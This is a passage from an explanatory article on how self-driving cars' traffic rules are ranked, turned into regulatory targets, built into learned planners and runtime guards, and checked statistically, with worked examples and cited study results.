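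In another of their tests, the ranking of the rules determined which vehicle the car hit. The planner detected two vehicles about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, both approaching at 1 m/s. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s and could brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², so it needed almost 13 metres to stop and could not avoid a collision. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike and scored them by impact speed, the car swerved into the opposite lane, which gave it more distance to slow down. When collisions for which the car was at fault ranked above those caused by others, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was driving the wrong way. The second ranking avoids blame but results in a faster crash, a trade-off the public might reasonably reject.

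### Relaxing the lowest-ranked rules first

A rulebook ranks paths but does not generate them. Xiao and colleagues, most of them at the driverless-car company Motional, compute the car's controls directly from the ranked rules. Their method needs a complete ranking, in which any two rules either rank equally or one ranks above the other. Each rule must require some quantity h to stay at or above zero at all times, as the drivable-area rule does with d.

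The method uses a control barrier function to convert each rule into a limit on what the car may do at each moment. In its simplest form, the limit is dh/dt ≥ −kh, where k is a positive constant. The closer h is to zero, the more slowly it may fall, so it never becomes negative. In the previous section's example, the car drifting towards the kerb was 0.11 metres from the edge after 1.5 seconds and approaching it at 0.32 m/s. With k = 1 per second, the limit at that distance is 0.11 m/s, so the car would already have had to steer away. Steering affects the distance only indirectly, through the car's heading, so the method repeats the construction on the rate of approach until the steering command appears in the condition. The functions must also be smooth, and the smallest of the four corner distances is not, so Xiao and colleagues enclose the car in a slightly larger shape that gives smooth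 distances.

At each time step, the computer looks for the controls that satisfy all these conditions with the least effort. If there are none, it relaxes the rules in order of rank. Suppose that the minimum speed ranks lowest, then lane keeping, then clearance from pedestrians. The steps for the car at 50 km/h are:

1. Enforce all three rules. This fails as soon as the pedestrian is in the way.
2. Relax the minimum speed. If the pedestrian is 20 metres ahead, the car can stop in its lane and the search ends here.
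3. Relax lane keeping. If the pedestrian is only 10 metres ahead, the car has to swerve.

When the method relaxes a rule, it adds the size of the breach to the objective it minimises, so the car leaves its lane only as far as it must. The limits on braking and steering stay fixed, since no ranking can change what the car can physically do.

Xiao and colleagues built the method into a software tool and ran it on several driving scenarios. They also use the tool to judge drives after the fact. A path fails if the tool can find another that the car could have driven and that breaks the ranked rules less. When every option breaks a rule, this is a better test than checking whether the car broke one. It would pass the swerve around the pedestrian at 10 metres and fail the same swerve at 20. But the tool can use information the car may not have had while driving, and its results are only as accurate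 as its model of the car and its record of where everyone was.

### Conflicts that nobody recorded

A recording shows how a driver ranks two rules only if the driver could not satisfy both. If every recorded driver had room to pass the van inside the lane, the data fit either ranking equally well. Careful drivers make such conflicts even rarer by slowing down early near children, so they never have to swerve. Filtering can remove the few conflicts that remain. For example, NAVSIM's filter would discard any scene in which the driver left the drivable area to avoid hitting someone.

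There are also many pairs of rules to rank. Censi and colleagues report that nuTonomy's production software had about 15 rules, or 105 pairs. They estimate that complete coverage of the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore, down to "do not scare farm animals", would take about 200 rules, or 19,900 pairs. They would sort the rules into about a dozen priority groups, which leaves 66 pairs of groups to rank. That is still a lot if each pair needs recorded examples of drivers forced to choose between the two.

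A simulator can create the missing conflicts and show what the planner does in them, but someone has to decide what the planner should do. In *Formal Methods to Comply with Rules of the Road in Autonomous Driving* (2023), a review of the field, Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues find no consensus on how far automated vehicles should follow prioritised rules. Their table of the literature lists 86 papers that specify only safety rules and ten that deal with priorities. The problem also matters in practice, since wrong prioritisation was a stated cause of one of the 2026 robotaxi recalls.

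Censi and colleagues argue that people should write the most important rankings by hand. They think national and global regulations, written after an informed public debate, should set the priorities for safety and liability, rather than engineers. A regulator can also read a written ranking before any car drives, and the ranking stays the same when the training data changes.

The case for learning rankings is strongest for the lower-priority rules, because there are many of them and customs differ from place to place. Censi and colleagues suggest learning some priorities from data, along with settings such as the gap local drivers leave when passing an obstacle. They say that this cannot compromise safety, even with adversarial data, as long as the safety rules rank highest. That holds only if the safety rules are complete, because a learned preference can still do harm in any situation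 they don't cover.

Learning from stated preferences also lets researchers study conflicts that no car has recorded, because they can show people two simulated paths and ask which is better. But the answers may be least reliable where they matter most, since few people have had to choose between hitting a pedestrian and swerving into traffic. A majority preference could also put more risk on a minority, such as cyclists. It seems reasonable to use such answers to rank comfort against progress, but to treat them only as evidence for public debate when lives are at stake.

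### A rate, a unit of exposure and a confidence level

A ranking determines which violations are justified. The car will also commit unjustified ones, because its sensors and predictions make mistakes, and no finite test can show that it never will. A testable requirement therefore needs a tolerated rate, the highest frequency of violation that it accepts. For example:

*Within its operating conditions, the car leaves the drivable area without a higher-ranked reason no more than once per 100,000 hours, shown with 95% confidence.*

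At a 95% confidence level, a car whose true violation rate is above the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing the test. A later section explains how many miles of testing this takes.

The words "without a higher-ranked reason" keep the requirement from penalising a car that swerves to save a pedestrian. But they could also excuse a car that swerves because it wrongly detects a pedestrian. Whoever counts the violations should therefore judge the reason by what was on the road.

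How strict a limit is also depends on whether exposure is measured in hours or miles. One death per 10 million hours is one per 300 million miles for cars that average 30 miles per hour, and one per 600 million miles for cars that average 60. A limit per hour is therefore stricter per mile for faster traffic.

### What standards and laws require

The main international standard on this subject is ISO 21448, which covers harm from a system that works as built but has an inadequate specification or limited abilities, such as a camera that fails to recognise an obstacle. ISO (2022) distinguishes acceptance criteria from validation targets. An acceptance criterion represents the absence of unreasonable risk, for example no more than one accident per X kilometres, with X taken from traffic statistics. A validation target is a test result that supports the claim that the car meets the criterion,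 for example no hazardous behaviour during Y hours of driving. The standard gives manufacturers a structure for the argument, but its definitions set no values for X or Y. They require only "a sufficient level of confidence" and define unreasonable risk as risk that is unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts". *Contributing Factors to Consider While Defining Acceptance Criteria and Validation Targets* (2022) notes that current practice relies heavily on databases of fatal accidents and studies of ordinary driving.

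European Union law comes closer to setting a number. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, defines unreasonable risk as an overall risk to occupants and other road users higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. An annex requires the manufacturer to define the acceptance criteria, taking into account any available data on accidents and on careful human driving. A footnote gives 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as a criterion that "could be considered" for market introduction. At an average of 30 miles per hour, that is about a third of the American death rate given in the first section.

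In the official guidance *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426*, Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues (2024) stress that the footnote is only an example. A manufacturer may count deaths per kilometre or per trip, or use injuries or collisions, if it can show that the result is at least as safe as a comparable service. They suggest comparing a robotaxi with taxis and a driverless shuttle with buses. They also note that the figure of 10⁻⁷ comes from accidents among all drivers, including careless ones, so a manufacturer may need a stricter threshold to match careful drivers.

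The latest amendment, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), leaves that annex unchanged but adds rules for cars that park themselves. These cars may travel at no more than 30 km/h and must avoid all collisions with people or obstacles in their path. This absolute rule is presumably workable because a slow car can resolve most conflicts by stopping. The approval authority sets the criteria for passing the tests.

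The UN's forum on vehicle regulations approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules consist of a UN Regulation and a Global Technical Regulation. Both require a system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The manufacturer has to demonstrate this in a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the January draft of the Global Technical Regulation took this approach instead of setting a single performance figure.

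"Competent and careful" sounds stricter than the EU's comparison with manual driving, but someone still has to translate it into a tolerated rate of violation. A proposed clarification, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, leaves this to manufacturers, who would explain how they apply the concept. It does not presume that any one approach is best, so two manufacturers could satisfy the same rule with different tolerated rates.

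The UN Regulation is not yet in force. Under a notice the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July, it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months, so it can take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. National rules are following the other text. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) reports that the United States planned to publish that draft for public comment, and that China was basing a national regulation on it, adding more detailed provisions.

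### Dividing the target among hazards

Engineers turn a target for deaths into a limit on how often a car may leave the drivable area by dividing the target among hazards and then estimating how often each kind of event kills someone. The table starts from the EU's example of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour. All the other inputs are invented for illustration.

| Hazard | Deaths allowed per hour | Deaths per event | Events tolerated |
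|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian or cyclist | 4 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 in 20 | 1 per 1.25 million hours |
| Hitting another vehicle | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 in 500 | 1 per 67,000 hours |
| Leaving the drivable area | 1 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 in 1,000 | 1 per 100,000 hours |
| Everything else, including hardware faults | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | – | – |

The allowances add up to 10⁻⁷. Each death must count in only one row, so the engineers need to decide in advance which row covers a car that mounts the pavement and hits a pedestrian. The tolerated rates depend on the third column as much as the second. If one departure in 100 is fatal, the tolerated rate for departures drops to one per million hours.

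A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive 10 hours a day covers 3.65 million hours a year. At one departure per 100,000 hours, the requirement allows about 37 departures a year from that fleet, and about 365 if the fleet grows to 10,000 cars. The risk per hour is the same, but the public and the regulator will see the larger yearly total.

Engineers can divide the allowance further when a violation needs several things to go wrong at once. Suppose a car meets a lane closure missing from its map once every 100 hours, and its cameras miss one such closure in 1,000. It would then enter a closed lane once every 100,000 hours, which would use up the whole allowance for leaving the drivable area. Ciuffo and colleagues accept this approach if the individual weaknesses are independent to a known degree. It makes testing easier, because engineers can estimate a miss rate of one in 1,000 from several thousand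 closures. But they have to measure it on closures that the map lacks. If those tend to be new and badly marked, a miss rate measured on ordinary closures will be too low, and so will the estimated violation rate.

A fleet can also meet an average limit while its risk is concentrated in one condition. Suppose that 1% of the fleet's hours are in snow and that it leaves the drivable area only in snow. It can then do so once per 1,000 hours in snow and still meet its overall limit of once per 100,000 hours. Ciuffo and colleagues warn that just adding up residual risks can lead to wrong conclusions, because the remaining failures tend to occur in rare conditions. A separate limit for each major condition would prevent this, but the car would then have to be driven enough in snow to show that it meets the limit there.

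## Building the constraint into a planner that learns from examples

Engineers can use a written constraint when training a planner, so that the planner learns to avoid violations. They can also use it during driving, when a separate component called a runtime guard checks each planned action and replaces any that would violate the constraint. Both approaches exist because copying careful drivers doesn't teach a planner where the edge of the road is or how to steer away from it.

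### What imitation leaves open

In a simple example, a car drives on a straight road, and y is the offset in metres of the middle of the car from the middle of its lane. The car leaves the drivable area when y exceeds 1.25 on either side. In all the recordings, y stays between −0.4 and 0.4, so the recordings are equally consistent with a limit of 0.5, 1.25 or 3 metres.

They are also consistent with very different ways of steering outside the recorded range. Suppose the expert removes half of the offset every half second. Planner A has learned to do this at any offset, while Planner B does it only up to 0.4 metres and steers straight ahead beyond that. Both reproduce every recorded action exactly, so both have a training error of zero. Suppose also that both cars have slightly misaligned wheels, which add 0.05 metres to y every half second. Both cars settle at 0.1 metres, where the correction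 cancels the drift, so an ordinary test drive would show no difference between them. Then a gust of wind pushes each car to 0.5 metres. Planner A's car is back at 0.3 metres half a second later, but Planner B makes no correction, and its car drifts to the edge in 7.5 seconds.

If a planner never recovers from a mistake, the expected number of bad steps grows roughly with the square of the drive's length. Suppose the planner has a small probability ε of making a mistake at each step of a drive with T steps. A mistake at step t spoils the remaining T − t steps, so the expected number of bad steps is about εT²/2. If the planner recovered after one step, the number would be εT. For ε = 0.001 and T = 100, that is 5 bad steps compared with 0.1.

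Acerbo, Alirezaei and colleagues observed this drift (*Safe Imitation Learning on Real-Life Highway Data for Human-like Autonomous Driving*, 2021). They recorded a person driving a Toyota Prius along a 29-kilometre road, kept the stretches where the car followed another vehicle, and trained a small neural network planner to reproduce the driver's path. When the network drove a simulated copy of the car, it left its lane within a few seconds.

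### Inferring constraints from what experts avoid

The experts' avoidance is itself a kind of evidence, and several research groups have tried to recover constraints from it. Saeidi Mobarakeh, Khamidehi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Soft Driving Constraints from Vectorized Scene Embeddings while Imitating Expert Trajectories*, trace this work to a method by Scobee and colleagues. It assumes that experts choose better paths more often, but never forbidden ones:

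P(path) = c(path) e^r(path) / Σ c e^r,

where r is the reward for taking a path, c is 1 if the path is allowed and 0 if it is forbidden, and the sum runs over all the available paths. Forbidding a path that no expert took makes the sum smaller and so raises the probability of every path that the experts did take. The algorithm searches for the constraints that make the demonstrations most probable.

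How much this reveals depends on whether the experts had a reason to break the rule. Suppose drivers choose among five paths at different distances from the middle of the lane, and the outer two leave the road. On a bend, cutting the corner saves time, so the reward rises by 1 for each metre. On a straight road, moving sideways gains nothing, and the reward falls by 2 for each metre. If nothing were forbidden, drivers would choose the paths with these probabilities:

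| Distance from the middle (m) | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bend | 6% | 10% | 16% | 26% | 43% |
| Straight road | 64% | 23% | 9% | 3% | 1% |

Suppose 20 drivers all avoid the outer two paths. On the bend, the probability of this happening by chance is less than one in ten billion, so something almost certainly forbids those paths. On the straight road, the probability is 41%, so the recordings provide almost no evidence about the edge.

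The method also tends to forbid too much. If none of the 20 drivers took the path at 1.0 metre, forbidding it would also raise the probability of the demonstrations, even though the path is legal. The algorithm therefore needs a rule for when to stop adding constraints. Someone also has to supply or estimate the reward. An expert who avoids the kerb because of a constraint looks the same as one who dislikes being near it.

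Later work, which Saeidi Mobarakeh and colleagues summarise, relaxes some of these requirements. Gaurav and colleagues infer soft constraints but still assume a known reward. Lindner and colleagues drop that assumption, and Kim and colleagues infer constraints shared by several tasks. Using several tasks seems promising, because drivers with different destinations have reason to approach different parts of the boundary. An engineer can write the drivable-area rule in one line, so inference seems more useful for customs that nobody has written down, such as how much room local drivers give a cyclist.

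### Perturbed recordings and off-road penalties

Engineers who already have the rule can use it to supply what the recordings lack. An early example is ChauffeurNet, a planner that Waymo researchers published in 2018. They trained it on perturbed recordings and added penalties for collisions and for leaving the road.

To perturb a recording, a program moves the car sideways from where it really was and constructs a path back to the expert's path. The planner learns from this how to recover, although no expert ever had to. In the lane example, moving the car to 0.8 metres and adding a path back to the middle would give planner B a training example that it fails.

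These corrections are artificial, and Acerbo and colleagues decided against them because, in a small dataset, invented manoeuvres could distort the driving style that the planner was supposed to copy. Perturbation is also harder for a planner that uses camera images, because someone has to generate the images that the camera would have recorded from the new position. Another method, DAgger, avoids invented corrections by asking the expert what to do in the situations that the learner reaches. Acerbo and colleagues ruled it out because their expert was a human driver.

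They added a penalty to the training loss instead. Their network outputs three points which, together with the car's current position, define a smooth curve. The curve always stays inside the polygon that the four points span, so a limit on the points also limits the curve. In simplified form, the loss is

(distance from the expert's path)² + K Σ ln(1 + e^z),

where z is how far a point lies beyond a limit, in metres, and is negative if the point lies within it. There is one limit for each side of the lane, adjusted for the car's width, and one for the vehicle ahead. Each term is 0.31 at one metre inside the limit, 0.69 at the limit and 1.31 at one metre beyond it. With K set to 1,000, crossing a lane line costs far more than deviating from the expert.

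In the simulated copy of the recorded drive, the planner with this penalty stayed in its lane where the one trained by imitation alone had drifted out. On an artificial curved track, it completed drives that the other planner could not, but it still broke a constraint in three scenarios. In those three, the vehicle ahead was travelling at close to the slowest speed tested, which left less time to react from the start.

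The penalty does not guarantee that the car stays in its lane. It is still above zero inside the lane, so it also pushes the car towards the middle, even if the human driver preferred another position. On a bend, the planned curve can cross the inside edge of the lane even when all of its defining points lie within the lane. More fundamentally, training applies the penalty only in situations that the training data contains. If every training situation starts near the middle of the lane, the planner soon stops proposing paths that cross the line, leaving the penalty little to correct. This is a good reason to combine penalties with perturbed recordings, as ChauffeurNet did.

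### Labelling rule-breaking paths as failures

A planner that generates several candidate paths can learn to reject the bad ones. Saeidi Mobarakeh and colleagues trained one network to score how closely each candidate resembles the expert's path (r) and another to estimate whether it obeys the rules (c, between 0 and 1). A program assigns the label 0 to each candidate that leads to a collision or leaves the map, and 1 to the candidate closest to the expert's path. It leaves the other compliant candidates unlabelled, since they may be good driving that the expert didn't choose. The second network learns to reproduce these labels. The planner combines the two scores with the same formula as before, dividing each candidate's c e^r by the sum of c e^r over all candidates.

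The researchers describe this as learning constraints from expert trajectories, but the zeros come from written checks. The experts supply only the ones.

They tested the method on recordings from German junctions and motorway traffic jams, with the planner driving in closed loop, so that each action affected what happened next. With labels for collisions and for leaving the map, the share of trajectories that crossed the road boundary fell from 0.4% to 0.0% at the junctions and from 0.3% to 0.0% in the traffic jams. Because these figures are rounded, the true rate could still be almost one in 2,000. Collisions fell from 29.6% to 23.1% of scenarios at the junctions and from 36.9% to 32.6% in the traffic jams, but remained common.

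The constraint is also soft, because the network's output never reaches zero. Suppose a path across the pavement has c = 0.01 and r = 6, and a legal path has c = 0.9 and r = 1. The values of c e^r are 4.0 and 2.4, so the planner ranks the pavement path higher. An engineer could prevent this by discarding every path with a low c, but this might discard all of them.

### Failures close to the expert's path

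The most informative failures are probably those that look almost like correct driving. Zhang and colleagues built their November 2026 planner NegWAM around such failures. The planner uses a single camera image to generate both a video of what will happen next and a four-second path. They trained it first by imitation, then on failures.

The researchers could not get the failures from the planner because eight paths sampled for the same scene differed by only 2 centimetres on average. Instead, they used the search described in an earlier section, which picks out library paths that stay close to the human driver's but score zero under NAVSIM's rules. The library came from GTRS, another team's system for scoring candidate paths. They excluded failures that were within 0.3 metres of the human's path on average, presumably because steering the planner away from those would also steer it away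 from the human's path. Half of the remaining failures were within 0.8 metres. At each training step, the program randomly draws up to 16 of the remaining failures for the current scene.

The failures enter the training in two ways:

- A repulsion term penalises the planner when its path comes too close to a failure. If the failure is a distance a from the expert's path and d from the planner's, the penalty is 0.9a − d, or zero if that is negative. For a failure 0.8 metres from the expert, the penalty starts when the planner's path comes within 0.72 metres of the failure. A planner that exactly copies the expert pays nothing.
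- A ranking term makes the network score how well a path suits the scene, and penalises it unless the expert's path scores well above the failures. This should teach the network that the same path can be safe in one scene and dangerous in another.

The extra training took 2 hours on four processors, after 22 hours of imitation. The researchers then removed the scoring component, so the finished planner is about as fast as before.

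On navhard, NAVSIM's set of difficult scenes, the planner's score rose from 37.7 to 40.4 out of 100. Further imitation without the failures reached 38.2, while adding only the repulsion term reached 39.1 and adding only the ranking term reached 38.8, so both terms appear to contribute. On the ordinary test scenes, the score rose from 92.2 to 93.3. The benchmark has no separate data for choosing settings, and the reported settings were the best of those tried on navhard, so 40.4 is probably slightly too high. The other settings scored between 39.0 and 39.8, which is still better than further imitation.

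Most of the improvement came from keeping to the road:

| Share of scenes that pass | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Drivable area, ordinary scenes | 96.7% | 98.4% |
| Drivable area, navhard real scenes | 88.7% | 94.4% |
| Drivable area, navhard generated follow-up scenes | 75.8% | 78.0% |
| No at-fault collision, ordinary scenes | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| No at-fault collision, navhard real scenes | 96.8% | 96.6% |
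| No at-fault collision, navhard generated follow-up scenes | 79.5% | 79.2% |

The planner roughly halved its off-road failures in both sets of real scenes, but it collided slightly more often. This may be because the road edge doesn't move, so the network can learn from the image why a path near the expert's fails, while a collision also depends on timing.

The gains also transferred unevenly to HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator on which the planner had no training. Its overall score rose from 27.2 to 30.6, entirely because its score in the easy scenarios rose from 64.0 to 81.7. Although the planner was trained to recognise failures, its score fell in the scenarios where failures were most likely, from 16.1 to 15.8 in the medium scenarios, from 16.1 to 14.2 in the hard ones and from 12.6 to 10.8 in the extreme ones.

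Zhang and colleagues state two limits that may help explain this. The planner learns only from failures in the fixed library, so it gets no direct negative examples of rare manoeuvres outside it. The labels also depend entirely on the evaluator, which gives every violation a zero, whatever its kind or severity. Any evaluator error therefore becomes a training error, including its failure to detect lane closures that are missing from the map. Zhang and colleagues also measure closeness by geometry, although two nearly identical paths can carry very different risks if the car drives them at different times.

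The paper shows two cases in which the new planner, NegWAM, did worse than the old one. In one, the human driver overtook a stopped vehicle on the left. NegWAM drove straight into the vehicle, while the old planner, which lacked the extra training, slowed down behind it.

### Penalties in a simulator

Labelled paths show a planner what to avoid in situations that an expert reached. Reinforcement learning also covers situations that the planner reaches through its own driving. The planner drives in a simulator, receives a reward or penalty for what happens, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total. With a penalty for leaving the road, it learns by trial and error to stay on the road, without putting a real car at risk.

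Zhang, Tu and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Realistic Traffic Agents in Closed-loop*, combined this with imitation to create realistic traffic for simulators. Their goal was to stay as close as possible to human driving subject to a constraint on infractions. Each collision or departure from the road scores −1 and everything else scores 0, and the constraint requires the expected total to be at least 0, which is possible only with no infractions at all. To train the system, they convert the constraint into a term in the loss with a fixed weight λ:

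loss = distance from human driving + λ × expected number of infractions.

They note that the penalty may not change the ideal solution, since a planner that perfectly imitated drivers who never leave the road would never leave it either. But a planner in training is imperfect, and it learns from the penalty which of its errors matter. The penalty also works in invented scenarios, such as a sudden cut-in, for which there is no human driving to copy. However, converting the constraint into a penalty weakens it. The original constraint allows no infractions, but with a fixed penalty weight, the system can accept an infraction if avoiding it would make the driving sufficiently unlike a human's.

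Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, show how much a simple penalty can achieve. They trained a planner by imitation in Boston and adapted it to Singapore, where traffic drives on the other side of the road, without any recordings of Singaporean drivers. They used the city's map, speed limits and traffic density to generate 25,600 scenarios in which copies of the planner drove all the vehicles. A vehicle scored 1 for reaching its goal, −0.75 for a collision and −0.75 for being off the road. A further term discouraged departures from the human driving habits the planner had learned in Boston.

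| Share of Singapore test drives | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Failed to reach the goal | 57.7% | 7.7% |
| Failed, with a departure from the road | 36.0% | 0.9% |
| Failed, with a collision | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Ran out of time only | 20.5% | 6.5% |

Some failed drives had both a departure and a collision. In the opposite direction, from Singapore to Boston, failures that involved leaving the road fell from 26.9% to 2.4%. The map of the new city was essential, because the same practice on Boston's roads helped much less in Singapore. A planner trained by imitation on 3,200 Singapore scenarios also did worse, reaching its goal in 55% of drives. For the drivable-area rule, then, a map and a penalty helped more than a moderate number of local demonstrations.

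The remaining rate is very high for a safety requirement. Each test drive lasts nine seconds, so 0.9% amounts to one departure in about 17 minutes, whereas the example in the previous section allowed one in 100,000 hours. The true rate may be higher, because the breakdown covers only failed drives and would miss a car that clipped the kerb but still reached its goal.

The reward may even encourage a car to leave the road in some cases. If the simulation lets a car continue after one time step off the road, a car that leaves for one step and then reaches its goal scores 1 − 0.75 = 0.25, while one that stays on the road and runs out of time scores 0. A larger penalty would reverse this preference, but any fixed set of weights allows trade-offs that a strict ranking of rules would forbid.

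Wang and colleagues don't present the planner as ready for real roads. Their simulator gives it the positions of vehicles and road edges directly, so it never has to recognise a kerb in a camera image. The simulator also moves cars by changing their position and heading, without modelling tyres or brakes. The planner gets little practice with anything the map leaves out, such as kerbside parking.

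### Checking plans while the car drives

These methods change what a planner tends to do, but none of them stops it from proposing a violation. A runtime guard checks each proposed plan before the car acts on it. The guard predicts where the plan would take the car, computes the plan's margin and changes the plan if the margin is too small.

Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2024), in *REDriver*, built a guard of this kind for Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. It sits between the component that plans the path and the component that converts the path into steering and braking. The rules are formulas in a language based on signal temporal logic. At each planning cycle, the guard works as follows:

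1. It combines the planned path with Apollo's predictions of other traffic and traffic lights, and computes the margin of the rule.
2. If the margin is at or below a chosen threshold, it finds the earliest moment at which this happens.
3. It calculates how the margin would change with each quantity at that moment, such as the car's speed or position.
4. It changes the quantity with the largest effect, out of those that the car can control. If the change makes the margin smaller, it halves the change and tries again.

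Suppose the plan is the earlier section's drift towards the kerb, with margins of 0.30, 0.11 and −0.05 metres after 1, 1.5 and 2 seconds. With a threshold of 0.20 metres, the guard would move the position at 1.5 seconds 9 centimetres farther from the kerb. Apollo then plans again, and the guard checks the new plan.

Step 3 requires derivatives, which are awkward for a minimum because it depends only on the smallest value, and which value is smallest can change abruptly. Sun and colleagues replace the minimum with a smooth approximation, −(1/a) ln Σ e^(−a xᵢ), which approaches the true minimum as a grows. They use a = 10, which gives 0.47 instead of 0.5 for the values 0.5 and 0.6.

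One of the paper's examples uses a red-light rule that applies within 2 metres of the stop line. The plan puts the car 8.15 metres from the line after 6 seconds, so the margin is 6.15, and then has the car cross the line as the light turns red. With a threshold of 10, the guard moves the planned position at 6 seconds back by 7.7 metres. It leaves the rest of the plan unchanged and doesn't check that the result is physically consistent, because it treats Apollo's planner as a black box. It relies on Apollo's controller to turn the altered plan into sensible braking.

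Sun and colleagues tested REDriver in simulated scenarios in which Apollo was known to break Chinese traffic laws. They ran each scenario 100 times at 13 thresholds. These are the numbers of runs that complied with the law on traffic lights:

| Junction | Apollo alone | Threshold 0 | Best threshold | Threshold 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double-lined | 40 | 73 | 99 | 80 |
| Single direction | 18 | 26 | 96 | 35 |
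| T-junction | 45 | 41 | 55 | 43 |

A low threshold makes the guard act too late, while a high one makes it alter plans that were fine. At the single-direction junction, the guard changed about 3% of the plans at most thresholds below 1.0 and more than 40% at thresholds of 1.0 and above. The gain at the T-junction is small for a different reason. In heavy traffic, Apollo sometimes issues an emergency stop command, which overrides the path, including the guard's repair.

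These numbers are weaker evidence of safety than they appear. At the first two junctions, Apollo mostly broke the law by hesitating at a green light, so much of the improvement consists of getting the car to move. The best thresholds also come from the same scenarios as the results. The researchers count a rule as enforced if more than half of the runs complied with it, and by that measure REDriver enforced seven of the full set of 14 traffic rules. They attribute the seven failures to features missing from the simulator, such as fog lights. The check itself took at most 12 milliseconds.

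*Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues, 2026) applies its guard one step later, to the final throttle, brake and steering commands. The guard protects TransFuser v6, a neural network that converts camera, radar and laser-scanner data into a path and a target speed. The guard's five rules cover obstacles on the planned path, the speed limit, red lights, pedestrians, and steering too sharply for the current speed. Each rule limits either acceleration or steering, and the guard picks the allowed command closest to the network's.

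The limits come from simple physics. A car that can brake at a rate a and is a distance d from a stop line can stop in time only if its speed is at most √(2ad). For a = 5 m/s² and d = 20 metres, that is 14 m/s, or 51 km/h. If the car is going faster, the guard makes it brake. Each intervention follows from a particular rule, so the guard is easier to audit than the network.

The researchers tested it on Fail2Drive, a benchmark with 100 pairs of simulated routes. Both routes in a pair have the same hazard in the same place, but in one the objects look different or are arranged differently from those in the training data.

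| | Network alone | With guard |
|---|---|---|
| Routes completed cleanly, unfamiliar version | 70.7% | 81.3% |
| Routes completed cleanly, familiar version | 93.3% | 92.3% |
| Driving score, unfamiliar version | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| Driving score, familiar version | 90.2 | 86.7 |

With the guard, collisions with pedestrians fell from 6.3% of routes to 3.0%, collisions with fixed parts of the scene from 15.0% to 7.7%, and collisions with vehicles from 4.7% to 3.3%. But the car drove too slowly on 92.0% of routes, up from 72.3%, and the share of routes that ran out of time rose by 5 to 8 percentage points. On Bench2Drive, a second benchmark with more familiar scenarios, the guard lowered the success rate from 99.0% to 94.8%. The Fail2Drive results for the network alone come from a public leaderboard and those with the guard from the researchers' own runs, so small differences may not be meaningful,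 but the gain on the unfamiliar routes is too large to dismiss for that reason.

None of the five rules concerns the drivable area. To enforce one that did, the guard would have to correct the steering, as the control barrier functions in the previous section do. Another limit on acceleration wouldn't be enough, since a car that brakes while steering towards the kerb may still hit it at a lower speed. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues illustrate the problem with a case in which the network plans a path into the oncoming lane. Their guard stops the car but can't find a better path.

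### What a guard still needs

For the rule itself, a guard largely removes the need for data about violations, because the formula needs no examples of them and the guard applies it to every plan regardless of what the planner learned. An engineer can add a rule against leaving the road and enforce it the same day without recording any departures.

But a guard can only apply the rule to the scene as the car's perception system detects it. Sun and colleagues assume accurate sensor data, and Patiño Idarraga and colleagues say that their corrections are safe only if the perception system detects the hazard correctly. If snow hides the kerb and the system places the road edge a metre too far out, the guard calculates a margin that is a metre too large and approves a path along the pavement. The system needs data from snowy conditions to learn to find a snow-covered kerb.

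This matters most when the planner and the guard depend on the same perception, because the same error can mislead both. Suppose a planner proposes leaving the drivable area once every 1,000 hours. A guard that stops 99% of these proposals would reduce the rate to once every 100,000 hours. But if half of the bad proposals occur because perception has put the road edge in the wrong place, the guard would pass all of those, and the car would leave the road once every 2,000 hours even if the guard stopped all the others. A 99% success rate measured on ordinary planning errors would not reveal this problem.

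An independent source of information helps a guard catch the network's mistakes. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues' guard takes most of its information from the network it is guarding, but it also uses radar to detect solid objects of any kind. In one test, the network accelerated towards a wall painted to look like open road. The camera-based detector missed the wall, but the radar detected it and the guard intervened. Radar is less likely to help with a painted edge line or a shallow kerb. For the drivable area, the second source might be a map, which fails in different circumstances from a camera. For example, a map can be wrong when a crew has closed a lane.

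Engineers also need ordinary driving data to measure how often a guard intervenes without cause. Each unnecessary intervention slows the car or changes its path, and braking for no reason in fast traffic creates a new hazard. The results on familiar routes and the effect of REDriver's threshold show that these interventions can greatly impair driving. Unlike violations, they are common enough to measure in normal driving.

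## What zero observed violations proves

A record with no violations is compatible with many violation rates, but a high rate would make such a record unlikely. For example, a planner that leaves the drivable area once every 50,000 miles on average has about a 14% chance of covering 100,000 miles without a departure. An upper confidence bound gives the highest rate that is still plausible given the record.

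### The rule of three

Suppose that every trial, such as one pass through a junction, has the same probability p of a violation, and that the trials are independent. One trial is clean with probability 1 − p, so all n trials are clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the less likely a clean record becomes. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record has only a 5% chance:

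(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so np ≈ 2.996 and

p ≈ 3/n.

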